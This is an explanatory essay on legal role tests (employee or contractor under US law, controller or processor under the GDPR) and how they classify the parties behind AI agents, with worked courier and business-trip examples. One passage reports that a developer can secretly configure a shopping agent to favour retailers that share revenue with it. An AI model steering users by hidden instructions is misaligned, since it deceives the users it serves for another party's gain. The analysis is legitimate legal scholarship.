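# Multi-factor legal tests for the role of an AI system, and how they fail

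## What role tests do and what they classify

A role test is a legal test that puts a person or company into a category from which duties follow. Employment law, tax law, data protection law and the law of agency all depend on such tests. If a courier counts as an employee, the company must follow wage rules and pay payroll taxes that would not apply to a contractor driving the same route. In data protection law, the company that decides why and by what essential means to process personal data is the controller, and it has heavier duties than a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. To choose a category, a court or regulator usually goes through a list of factors and judges where the case falls overall. The people who wrote these lists had human workers and ordinary firms in mind. Companies now give AI systems work that would once have made somebody an employee, a processor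 or a legal agent (a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control), and courts and regulators have to work out what result the lists give when software does the work.

Assigning a role reduces the number of questions the parties have to litigate. If legislatures attached each duty directly to the facts that justify it, ten relevant facts and twelve duties would create 120 possible connections to dispute. With a role, the court decides once whether the worker is an employee, and the twelve duties follow. A role also gives an injured outsider somebody to sue. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the US common law on people who act for others, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* includes this rule, known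 as vicarious liability, which doesn't require the victim to show that the employer was careless.

The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, gave a similar reason for the role of controller in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020). The role exists to secure accountability and effective protection for the people whose data is processed. The Board therefore concluded that a party's role depends on what it actually does, so the parties cannot settle it by a label in a contract or by bargaining. This is called a functional test. The Board also wants authorities to read "controller" broadly enough that nobody can get round the rules, and mainly in the light of data protection law, even where copyright or competition law has overlapping concepts. On this view, a company has a role only under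 a particular statute, so it can be a processor under one and an employer under another, and each finding needs its own test.

### The parts of a role test

Suppose a court has to decide whether a courier is an employee. It collects the facts that the test lists, such as who sets the hours and who owns the van. It decides whether each fact counts for or against employee status, and how strongly. Then it considers the facts together and decides whether they are enough to make the courier an employee. If they are, all the duties attached to that status apply at once.

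A simple notation captures these steps. Let xᵢ be the score of factor i, running from 0 (the fact points entirely away from the role) to 1 (it points entirely towards it). Let wᵢ be the weight of that factor, and T the threshold. The role applies when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

Under a test with ten factors of weight 1 and a threshold of 6, a courier who scores 5.9 gets none of an employee's rights, and a courier who scores 6.0 gets all of them. Much of the trouble with role tests comes from attaching all-or-nothing duties to a score that can change by small amounts.

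Courts do not compute this sum, and English judges have said that they should not. British lawyers quote *Hall v Lorimer*, a tax case about a freelance vision mixer in television, in which the judge's task was "to paint a picture from the accumulation of detail" and then to stand back from it. HMRC, the British tax authority, sets out the case in *ESM7160*, a page of its staff manual. HMRC's *ESM0556* adds that some details matter more than others, and that the same detail can matter more in one situation than in another. The weights in the sum therefore depend on the case, and since no judge has to state them, a losing party can rarely show that they were wrong.

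So the formula is a caricature, but it is useful because anyone who applies it must answer questions that people can avoid when they use the language of painting, such as how much is enough and how far one changed fact can move the result. HMRC has built something close to a calculator, an online tool called Check Employment Status for Tax. Mondaq's *Football referees are not employees HMRC loses latest bout against PGMOL* raises fresh doubts about the tool's reliability after a 2026 ruling that football referees were not employees.

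### Ways of combining the factors

In a totality test the court weighs all the factors together, with no fixed weights and no factor decisive alone. The standard American statement comes from a 1968 Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. United Insurance*. The company's "debit agents" looked like contractors because they worked mostly away from its offices and chose their own hours, but they lacked the independence and initiative that contractors normally have. The Court held that there was "no shorthand formula or magic phrase" and that a decision-maker had to assess every aspect of the relationship. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that passage and observed that the ten factors it had to apply, which were not exhaustive, did not lend themselves to a bright-line rule.

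In the notation, "no factor decisive alone" means that no single weight reaches the threshold (wᵢ < T for every i), so no fact is sufficient. It also means that the weights of any all-but-one set of factors together reach T, so no fact is necessary, and strength on those factors can make up for weakness on the remaining one.

Some tests name core factors, which count for more than the rest. Suppose a test has two core factors worth 3 each, four ordinary factors worth 1 each, and a threshold of 5. If both core factors point fully to the role, they total 6 and settle the case. If neither points to it at all, the ordinary factors total at most 4 and cannot reach the threshold. If the core factors split, the court must weigh the ordinary factors and needs two of them to find the role. Such a test is therefore easier to predict only when its core factors agree.

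A conjunctive test requires every listed condition to hold, so a strong showing on one cannot offset a failure on another. Under the ABC test, which several US states use to classify workers, a hiring company that wants to treat a worker as a contractor must prove three conditions and loses if it fails to prove any one of them. Tests built from separate steps are similar. Johnston (2021), in *Stepification*, traced how American courts replaced several older balancing doctrines with multistep inquiries in which each step is a discrete question.

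Real tests mix these forms. In *Atholl House*, a dispute over a BBC presenter's tax, the English Court of Appeal explained that employment has two preconditions, the right of control and mutuality of obligation (roughly, that each side owes the other something, typically work and pay). Courts weigh the other factors only once both preconditions are met. According to the summary from Temple Tax Chambers, the court found no conflict between this approach and the painted picture of *Hall v Lorimer*. A relationship can also meet both preconditions and still fall short of employment, as the referees' case shows according to the commentary on Mondaq.

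Under a rebuttable presumption, the decision-maker assumes the role applies, sometimes after proof of a few basic facts, unless the party contesting it brings enough evidence to displace it. That evidence may be judged by a totality test or a conjunctive one. The ABC test, for example, presumes employment unless the hiring party proves all three of its conditions. Presumptions matter most when evidence is thin or held by one side, as is common in disputes with a company that runs an AI system and keeps its logs.

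### Parties and systems

Under current law, an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, cannot be an employee, a processor or a legal agent, whatever the factors in a test suggest. Only persons can hold these roles, and in law a person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can have rights and duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as mere property, which bears no duties and so incurs no direct liability. According to AI Frontiers' commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), American courts have not settled how to classify AI, with product, service and platform all possible. The commentary counts four states with laws against AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) lists as enacted in April 2026, provides that "person"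 in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program or any type of machine. The commentary expects these laws to have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights or duties to lose; the laws mainly stop judges from changing that.

The individual tests contain the same barrier. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one "person" assents to another "person" acting on its behalf and under its control, and the other consents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, contrast this with the computer scientist's "agent", a program that perceives its surroundings and selects actions expected to serve an objective. They conclude that AI agents are "fundamentally software". An AI agent cannot enter an employment contract either, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. The paper proposes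 an "Agent Workforce Mandate" instead, which would set out what the system may do and when its work ends. The people or companies responsible for the system would sign it, and the system would not be a party.

"The AI's role" is therefore shorthand. It often means the role of the vendor, the company that supplies the system or a service built on it. It can also mean the role of the deployer, which uses the system in its own activity. Sometimes it means the system's function, such as screening job applications, rather than a legal role.

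European law separates function from role more clearly than most. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act does not define "agent". The Act covers AI systems in general, and the rules that apply to an agent depend on its field of work, its actions and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks CVs is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions mostly triggers transparency duties, unless it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. These categories classify the system, but the duties fall on the parties involved, namely the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the system (the Act's near equivalent of a vendor) and the deployer. One company can be both system provider and deployer. The paper adds that earlier scholarship had already found the Act's assumption of "fixed actor roles" under strain where systems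 adapt and delegate.

Some scholars would rather classify the system itself. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues for statuses between thing and person, graded to the entity in question. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors would place legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them persons, a proposal summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The argument for such duties is that an agent that acts in the world will either comply with the law or break it, however it is classified, which is why *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls such agents de facto subjects of law. The best-known objection, at least to full personhood, is "responsibility laundering", in which people would hide behind their software. AI Frontiers acknowledges this danger but replies that an agent with its own goals might respond to penalties, and that without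 some legal status for the agent, it could be hard to hold anybody liable for what it does on its own initiative.

That last worry seems overstated as a point about law in general, because legal systems have long made one party answer for an actor without standing. Slaves were not persons under Roman law, but *Operational Agency* notes that masters were liable for their slaves' commercial dealings, to an extent that depended on what the masters had authorised. It is fair to ask whether today's rules hold the right party liable in the right cases, but that question concerns vendors and deployers, the only roles a court can assign for now.

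### A business trip arranged three ways

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), illustrates the distinction with an organisation that has to arrange a trip for an employee. An AI agent finds the trip in the employee's calendar, contacts hotels, and checks the exchange rate, the state of the transport routes, the weather forecast and the news. It then chooses, buys the tickets and sends the employee the itinerary. The authority notes that an office assistant used to do all this with the same data and services, or the organisation hired an outside travel agency, which might also have had access to the calendar. It advises starting the legal analysis by imagining the human version, to avoid the "technological fog" that the mere mention of agentic AI can cause. It expects the data protection analysis to be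 the same for the agent, the assistant and the agency.

The example is useful beyond data protection because the task stays the same while the doer changes, so any difference in legal result must come from the test. The assistant is the organisation's employee, and the agency is a separate company under contract. If the organisation runs the AI agent entirely on its own machines, there may be no separate party behind it. Alternatively, the organisation may buy trip-planning as a service from a vendor, which is then in roughly the same position as the agency.

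The choice of hotel is the hard part. A factor about discretion clearly applies to a human assistant who picks the hotel, because the judgement is hers. When software picks it, a court has to attribute that judgement to somebody, and the usual lists of factors contain no rule for doing so. The AEPD names three influences on an agent's behaviour: the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its goals and the tools it can reach. These influences may conflict. The Regulatory Review notes that a developer can configure a shopping agent, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. A developer could do the same with hotels. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work the Review describes, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that they fall outside agency law's existing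 categories.

Changing one setting can also change how a test scores an agent. The Spanish agent starts work unprompted when it finds a trip in the calendar. Desai and Riedl imagine one that waits for a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. A firm could turn one into the other with a software update, without hiring or dismissing anyone, and the score on a factor such as "who initiates the work" would change.

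This raises two questions about every role test. The first is whether it can classify the parties behind a capable AI system stably, so that the answer stays the same across courts and software versions. The second is whether it invites strategic structuring, in which firms arrange contracts, settings or organisation to obtain the less burdensome role. The threshold is a reason to fear that it does, because a firm that scores 6.1 where the line is 6 can shed the entire bundle of duties by changing one or two facts, and with software the facts are often easy to change.

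## Employee or contractor: how the weighing works

American courts and agencies use three main tests to decide whether a worker is an employee, and the same courier can be a contractor under one and an employee under another. The oldest is based on the hiring party's right to control the work. Federal wage law uses a broader test, based on whether the worker depends economically on the hiring party. California and several other states apply the ABC test under many of their labour laws. Under that test, a worker is an employee unless the hiring party proves all three of its conditions.

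### The right to control

The common-law test grew out of accident claims. When a servant injured a stranger, judges had to decide whether the master should pay, and they reasoned that a master who could direct the work should answer for how it went. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the test in 1958 in § 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency. A servant (today, an employee) performs services for somebody who controls, or has the right to control, the physical conduct of the work. To apply this definition a court considers ten matters, among others:

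- how much control the agreement gives the hirer over the details of the work
- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that locality usually do such work under an employer's direction or as unsupervised specialists
- how much skill the occupation requires
- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the engagement lasts
- whether the hirer pays by time or by the job
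- whether the work belongs to the hirer's regular business
- whether the parties believe they are creating an employment relationship
- whether the hirer is in business at all

The right to control counts even if the hirer never uses it. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a full-time cook, who counts as a servant even though everybody understands that the employer will not interfere with the cooking. Wide discretion alone therefore doesn't make somebody a contractor.

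In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when a federal statute uses the word "employee" without a helpful definition, courts should assume Congress intended the common-law test to apply. Robert Darden sold insurance only for Nationwide, under a contract that let the company cancel his retirement benefits if he later sold for its competitors nearby. He did, Nationwide cancelled the benefits, and he sued under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. ERISA protects employees but defines an employee as an individual "employed by an employer", which the Court found circular.

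The Court took its list of factors from a 1989 copyright case about a sculpture. The list overlaps heavily with § 220 and adds a few items, including whether the hirer can assign further projects, whether it provides employee benefits and how it treats the worker for tax. Benefits and tax treatment are the hirer's own choices, so a company that wrongly treats its workers as contractors oddly gains some evidence that they are contractors, though neither fact can decide a case alone.

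### Economic reality

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which governs the federal minimum wage and overtime pay, defines employment more broadly. Under the Act, to "employ" somebody includes "to suffer or permit to work". The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Darden* that these words cover some people who would not be employees at common law, according to the Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the proposal that led to the newest federal rule.

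The test for this broader idea comes from two decisions the Court issued on the same day in June 1947. *United States v. Silk* concerned social security taxes on men who unloaded coal and men who drove trucks. The Court named five factors: degree of control, opportunity for profit or loss, investment in facilities, permanency of the relationship and skill. It added that none was controlling and the list was not complete. The unloaders brought only their labour and simple tools and had no chance to profit or lose by how they managed the work, so they were employees. The drivers owned their trucks and hired their own helpers, and the Court held that they were contractors.

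In *Rutherford Food v. McComb*, the Court applied similar reasoning to the wage law and held that meat boners in a slaughterhouse were employees. They worked on the company's premises with its equipment, and a manager watched them closely. They earned more if they worked efficiently, but the Court thought this was closer to piecework than to running an enterprise. It also noted that they were part of an "integrated unit of production" alongside the company's own staff.

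In both cases the factors help answer one question, which is whether the worker depends on the hirer for work or is in business for herself. Dependence has a narrow meaning here, and a worker's total income doesn't matter. The Department of Labor gives the example of a woman who does renovation work full-time for a construction company, at a fixed hourly rate and on tasks the company picks, and who also owns part of a very profitable food truck. She is an employee in her construction job, and the food truck does not change that.

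Congress disliked the Court's broad reading and amended the labour relations and social security statutes so that the common-law test would govern them. It left the wage law alone, which is why the two tests still exist side by side. Over the following decades, the federal appeals courts modified the factors. Some began to compare the worker's investment with the hirer's. Many replaced "integrated" with "integral", meaning important to the hirer's business, which is a much easier condition to meet. Two appeals courts using the same six factors disagreed about whether pickle pickers were employees.

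### Three federal rules in six years

Since January 2021, the Department of Labor, which enforces the wage law, has issued three rules on how to weigh the factors. They differ mainly on whether the rule itself should give some factors more weight than others.

The 2021 rule, from the last days of the first Trump administration, named five factors and made two of them core: control over the work, and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The Department had reviewed decades of court decisions and found that the outcome tended to follow those two. It was also responding to a complaint, made by Judge Frank Easterbrook in a 1987 wage case, that without a rule to sort the material facts from the immaterial, "we might as well examine the facts through a kaleidoscope".

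The Biden administration delayed this rule and then withdrew it. A federal court in Texas set aside both steps in March 2022, so the 2021 rule had been in force all along. The Department of Labor then replaced it with a totality test that took effect on 11 March 2024 and had six factors: opportunity for profit or loss, investment, permanence, control, whether the work was integral to the hirer's business, and skill and initiative. The Department argued that giving two core factors greater predetermined weight, as the 2021 rule had, was in tension with longstanding case law.

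On 1 May 2025, under the second Trump administration, the Department of Labor told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule and to use a 2008 fact sheet instead. The rule stayed in force for private lawsuits, so an investigator and a judge assessing the same courier can now start from different official texts.

The final rule that the Department announced on 19 November 2026 ends that arrangement and goes back to core factors. The Department of Labor (2026) lists five, with the direction in which each points:

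- **Control over the work (core).** Workers who set their own schedules, choose their projects and can work for others look like contractors. Hirers who fix the schedule or workload, or in effect demand exclusivity, look like employers.
- **Opportunity for profit or loss (core).** This favours contractor status if workers can gain or lose through their own initiative or their investment in equipment or helpers. It favours employee status if they can raise their earnings only by working longer or faster.
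- **Skill.** Specialised skill that the hirer does not supply favours contractor status.
- **Permanence.** A fixed end date or sporadic work favours contractor status, and an open-ended relationship favours employee status.
- **Integration.** Work that forms part of the hirer's production process favours employee status, however important or unimportant the work is.

If both core factors point to the same status, there is a "substantial likelihood" that it is the correct one. In the Department's example, a woman works from home, accepts or declines projects as she likes, sets her schedule and negotiates her pay with several companies. Under the 2024 rule, the Department argued, control, opportunity and skill suggested she was a contractor, while her lack of major investment, her continuous relationship with one company and the importance of her work to it suggested she was an employee. A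 cautious company might have avoided hiring her as a contractor. Under the 2026 rule, both core factors favour contractor status, and the other factors are unlikely to outweigh them.

The rule gives much less help when the core factors split. No factor or set of factors settles the matter automatically. The decision-maker weighs all five, and the core ones are the most probative. If the two core factors are equally strong, the three minor factors determine the result, so the hardest cases would depend on the factors the Department considers least informative. But the Department assigns no weights, so a judge could also find one core factor much stronger than the other and decide the case on that basis.

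The rule also narrows what counts as control. Requiring a worker to obey the law, meet safety standards, carry insurance or keep to agreed deadlines does not count for or against employment. Lockridge (2026) explains in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity* that a trucking company can require drug tests and delivery deadlines without turning its owner-operators into employees, though further restrictions on how they work may do so. Unlike the 2021 version, the new text adds that detailed instructions on how, when or where to work can still indicate control even if the hirer calls them safety rules.

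The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) gives the date as 22 January 2027, citing the law firm Michael Best. The firm's lawyers expect such rules to keep shifting back and forth as administrations change.

Trucking companies, freelancers and business groups brought five lawsuits over the 2024 rule, and the courts paused all of them while the Department reconsidered it. In November, Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, counted four as still technically pending. Three of the five had failed in the trial courts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they could not show the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. Opponents of the 2026 rule may face the same obstacle if they challenge it directly.

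The proposed rule may face a more serious test in an ordinary wage case. *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the general duty of courts to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A judge who thinks the wage law requires a totality test can therefore hold that it does. Under the proposed text, employers could still defend themselves by pleading good-faith reliance on the rule if a court later rejected it.

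Critics and the Department of Labor disagree about whether the core factors weaken the law. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to labour unions, opposed the 2021 version, and its *Department of Labor proposes new rule* (2026) describes the new standard as weaker than the one it replaces. The Department replies that it enforced the 2021 standard successfully, citing among other cases $1.6 million in back wages and damages for 188 workers whom a North Carolina contractor had misclassified. Such cases show that the standard can catch misclassification, but not how many workers it missed. The Department also estimates the rule's benefits at $2.63 billion a year, assuming that the number of contractors grows by 2%. It expects most of the benefit to come from people entering the labour force, but critics worry that some of the growth would come from employers relabelling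 employees as contractors.

### The ABC test

California reached its test through a case about couriers. Dynamex, a delivery company, had treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors. They used their own vehicles and paid for their own fuel. A driver who had worked for the company for about two weeks sued on behalf of the rest. In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that for the state's wage orders, which regulate pay, hours and breaks, a worker counts as an employee unless the hirer proves all of the following:

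- **A.** The worker is free from the hirer's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C.** The worker customarily engages in an independently established trade, occupation or business of the same nature as the work.

A worker who sues under the federal wage law ordinarily has to prove that she is an employee, while in California the hirer has to prove that she is not. In the court's examples for condition B, a shop that calls a plumber to fix a leak hires somebody for work outside its usual business, but a clothing manufacturer that hires people to sew dresses at home from its own cloth does not. Condition C requires that the worker has actually set up a business, not just that she was free to.

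The court chose this test because it thought weighing all the circumstances left workers and companies unable to predict the answer and made evasion easier. The legislature agreed, and from 1 January 2020 a statute known as AB 5 extended the test to the state's Labor Code and Unemployment Insurance Code. It also exempted many occupations, including doctors, lawyers and insurance agents, for whom an older multi-factor test usually applies. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 22, which lets app-based ride-hailing and delivery companies treat their drivers as contractors if the companies meet certain conditions. California's experience suggests that a test that requires every condition to be met moves some of the argument from the facts of a case to the list of exemptions.

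Federal law can also displace part of the test. Congress bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies. In 2016 the federal appeals court for New England held that this ban overrode condition B of the Massachusetts test for FedEx drivers. In 2021 the federal appeals court covering California let AB 5 apply to truckers.

### One courier under three tests

Suppose a courier in California delivers for a parcel company. She picks her working days and may refuse a route without penalty. The company pays $2 a parcel and will not negotiate. She owns her van, which costs her $250 a week to run, and on Saturdays she drives for a rival. Her only training was half an hour with the company's app. The arrangement has lasted three years and has no end date. Her contract calls her an independent contractor. The routes are scheduled in advance, so Proposition 22's rules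 for on-demand delivery do not apply.

| Fact | Right to control | Economic reality (2026 rule) | ABC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks her days, may refuse routes | Contractor | Contractor (core: control) | Helps the company on A |
| Company fixes the price per parcel | Contractor, since pay is by the job | Employee (core: profit or loss) | Little bearing |
| Owns the van | Contractor | Contractor (core: profit or loss) | Helps a little on C |
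| Drives for a rival on Saturdays | Contractor | Contractor (core: control) | Helps a little on C |
| Needs no special skill | Employee | Employee | Little bearing |
| Three years, no end date | Employee | Employee | Little bearing |
| Her route is the last leg of the company's only business | Employee | Employee | Company fails B |
| **Likely result** | **Contractor** | **Employee, narrowly** | **Employee** |

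Under the common-law test, she is probably a contractor because the company largely leaves her alone, she supplies the main piece of equipment, and both sides believed they were making a contract between businesses. A court could still find her an employee based on the three facts that favor that finding, but control is the most important factor and she has most of it.

The federal result is closer than it looks in the table, because it can depend on how a judge views the driver's van. The fixed price and the van both bear on her opportunity for profit or loss. If the judge concludes that she can earn more only by delivering more parcels, that factor favours employee status. The two core factors then point in opposite directions, and skill, permanence and integration all favour employment. But if the judge decides that running her own van gives her a real chance to profit from good management,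 both core factors favour contractor status, and the other three probably can't outweigh them. Under the 2024 rule, her investment was a separate factor, and the judge could also have compared her one van with the company's depots and vehicles.

Under the ABC test, she is an employee regardless of these factors. She delivers parcels for a company whose business is delivering parcels, so the company cannot prove condition B.

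If the courier could negotiate the price of each route and the other facts stayed the same, she would probably be a contractor under the federal test, because she would control both her work and, to a real extent, her profit. The ABC result would not change, because she would still be doing the company's usual work. The company could change that result only by going into a different business or by persuading a court that her work was never part of its usual business.

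### What turns on the answer

Her classification affects her wages most immediately. Say that she delivers 500 parcels in a 50-hour week and earns $1,000. If she is an employee under federal wage law, her regular rate is $20 an hour, and the company owes her an extra $10 for each of the ten hours above 40, or $100 in total. California's Labor Code also requires employers to reimburse necessary expenses, so the company would have to cover the $250 for the van. Signing the contract does not affect her federal wage rights, because workers cannot waive them.

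Tax law uses the common-law test, and the Department of Labor notes that its new rule does not change the Internal Revenue Code. An employer withholds income tax and pays its own 7.65% share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $76.50 on $1,000 of wages. A contractor pays both shares, roughly 15.3% of net earnings. On these facts the courier is probably a contractor for tax and an employee for overtime, so the company has to account for the courier differently for each.

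Liability to outsiders also depends mainly on the right to control. Suppose she knocks down a cyclist while hurrying to finish a route. If she is an employee acting within the scope of her work, the company is vicariously liable. If she is a contractor, the company generally isn't liable, and the cyclist must recover from her or her insurer. AB 5 does not change this, since it covers the labour and unemployment codes and the wage orders but not injury claims. The company can therefore owe her overtime because she is an employee under AB 5, but owe the cyclist nothing because she is a contractor for the injury claim.

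The usual defence of the contractor rule is that contractors run their own businesses, so they can manage the risks, insure against them and build the cost into their prices. This is persuasive for a building firm but weaker for a courier who cannot change her price and may have no more insurance than the law requires.

Courts have made several exceptions, and they matter beyond couriers because a company that buys work from an AI vendor usually hires the vendor as a contractor. The hirer remains liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring a courier it knew had a record of dangerous driving. It can also be liable if it kept control over the part of the work that caused the harm and used that control badly. A delivery schedule that nobody could meet at legal speeds might count.

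Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that the hirer may delegate the task but remains liable for it. A business that invites the public onto its premises usually cannot escape responsibility for their safety by hiring a maintenance firm. In interstate trucking, federal rules require a carrier that leases a truck and driver to take exclusive possession and control of the truck during the lease, and courts have often relied on those rules to hold the carrier liable. Hirers are also liable for contractors who do inherently dangerous work, such as blasting or demolition, but ordinary driving does not qualify.

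Finally, a hirer can be liable because of how the arrangement looked to the victim. Emergency room patients reasonably assume that the doctors are hospital employees, and many courts hold the hospital responsible for the doctors' negligence even when they are contractors. This would rarely help the cyclist, because even if the van had the company's logo on its side, he was not relying on the logo when the van hit him.

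## Controller or processor: who decides why and how data are used

Data protection law also puts the heavier duties on whoever is in charge, but the test is who makes decisions about data rather than who controls work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a controller in Article 4(7) as a person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Article 4(8) defines a processor as a person or body that processes the data on a controller's behalf. Processing covers nearly anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, including collecting, storing, consulting and deleting it.

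The controller needs a legal ground for the processing, must tell people what it does with their data, and must be able to prove that it complies. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and return or delete it when the service ends. Regulators can fine either one, but a company that supplies software to thousands of customers would usually much rather be a processor.

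### What a controller has to decide

A company that hires a specialist rarely dictates every detail of the work, so a controller need not decide all the means of processing. In *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says the controller must always decide the purpose and the "essential means", which are the types of data, the people they concern, how long the data are kept and who gets access. The processor may decide "non-essential means", such as the choice of software and the details of security.

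In one of the Board's examples, an employer hires a firm to run its payroll and tells it whom to pay, how much, by what date, how long to keep the records and what to send to the tax authority. The firm is a processor, even though it picks its own software and decides which of its clerks can open the files. It passes the payment details to a bank, which decides for itself what data it needs and how long to keep them. The employer has no influence over those decisions, so the bank is a separate controller.

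The Board assesses the role separately for each processing operation, so a company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another, even with the same file on the same day. Both roles arise under the same law, whereas the courier in the previous section was a contractor under one law and an employee under another.

A service provider can choose its own tools and still be a processor, but discretion over the data itself can make it a controller. An accounting firm that audits a client without detailed instructions, and decides what data it needs and how long to keep it, is a controller. If the client gives it very detailed instructions and the law imposes no specific duties on the firm, it is a processor. A law firm that decides which information to use in a client's case is a controller. A call centre that uses its own software and infrastructure, but handles customers'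 data only as the client instructs, is a processor.

The Board accepts a contract's terms as evidence of who decides, but a label in the contract does not settle the role. The payment network SWIFT, for example, claimed unsuccessfully to be a processor. A provider can write all the terms and still be a processor. If a business stores customer records with a large cloud company on a non-negotiable contract, the business is the controller because it chose that provider for its own purposes. The cloud company is a processor as long as it only stores the data as instructed.

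That last example treats clicking "accept" as a significant decision by the customer. The Board tries to make that decision meaningful by requiring the provider to describe its service in detail, so that the customer can approve it and ask for changes, but a small business buying from a very large vendor is unlikely to get them. When the draft was out for comment, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked the Board to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power.

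The Board wants authorities to consider all the relevant facts when they work out who made the decisions. But if they find that a supplier used the data for its own purpose, that alone makes it a controller for that use, so this is not a pure totality test.

### How the Court of Justice widened control

Two or more parties can be controllers of the same operation. They may decide together, or make separate decisions that complement each other, where the processing would be impossible without both of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has used this idea to classify companies as controllers even when they seem to have decided rather little.

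In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a training company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook used data about the page's visitors to improve its advertising and gave the company statistics about them. The Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it had set parameters, including its target audience, even if it had no access to the underlying data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website to make its goods more visible on the network. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller when the button collected visitors' data and sent it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Embedding the button was a decision about the means, even though the shop hadn't designed it.

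*Russmedia* (2025) extended this to a company that ran a Romanian marketplace for small advertisements. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court found for the company because it was merely a host, and a further appeal led to questions for the CJEU. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the marketplace was a controller because the advertisement, although placed by a user, reached the public only through the marketplace.

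Russmedia had no say in what the advertisement contained. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, traces the finding that it was a controller to other facts. The terms of use let the company copy, modify and distribute advertisements and pass them to partners, so it was not publishing solely on behalf of the user. It also set the parameters for spreading the advertisements and let people post anonymously. The Court therefore looked at what the terms allowed the company to do, much as the common-law employment test counts a right to control even if the hirer never uses it. This is consistent with the Board's distrust of labels, because a clause that lets a company reuse content gives it power over data in a way that a clause calling it a processor does not.

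Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in the case, had reached the opposite result. According to a commentary on LexBlog, he reasoned that only the advertiser determined the purpose, since Russmedia could not know why anyone posted an advertisement. He concluded that the company was a processor for the data in the advertisements and a controller for its users' account data.

The same commentary argues that *Russmedia* depended on its particular facts and that lawyers should not apply it too broadly. The data was highly sensitive, the harm was severe, the company had reserved unusually useful rights, and the victim had no way to find the anonymous poster. A marketplace with narrower terms and a different design might not be a controller. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* agrees that the ruling depends on a specific combination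 of factors, but describes a wider tendency to treat platforms as controllers whenever their design or terms show a more than passive role. Woods thinks it unclear how many of the factors a court must find. She notes that the Court seems to list them as alternatives, any one of which might be enough.

The argument from sensitivity seems to me to be the weaker part of the objection.

The definition of a controller does not mention the sensitivity of data. Sensitivity mainly affected Russmedia's duties once it was a controller. It had to screen advertisements for sensitive data before publication, check who was posting them, and refuse those without consent or another legal exception. The point about the combination of facts is stronger, because the ruling does not show which of those facts Russmedia could have changed to avoid being a controller.

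### The services an agent calls on

An AI agent that arranges a trip may contact a dozen outside services in a few minutes, and the question of roles arises for each one. The AEPD addresses this question with a list of cases. If the agent runs entirely on the organisation's own machines and contacts no outside service, there is no other party to classify. Otherwise, the classification depends on what passes between the agent and the service.

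| What happens | The authority's example | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches non-personal information, and the service cannot link the request to a user | Opening hours, the value of financial assets | None |
| The agent sends non-personal material for some task, and the service cannot link it to a user | Translation, storage | None |
| The agent sends such material, and the service links it to a user in order to do the task | Saving the context of earlier exchanges | Processor |
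| The agent sends personal data for some task | The same kinds of service | Processor |
| The agent fetches personal data that another organisation holds for its own activity | A car rental company's billing data on an employee | Separate controller |
| The agent passes personal data to an organisation for that organisation's own activity | A clinic reporting treatment costs to an insurer | Separate controller |
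| Another company supplies the whole agent as a service | An agent in the position of an outside travel agency | Processor |

On this list, the service that supplies the trip's weather forecast has no role, the vendor that hosts the agent is a processor, and a hotel that takes the booking for its own business is probably a separate controller.

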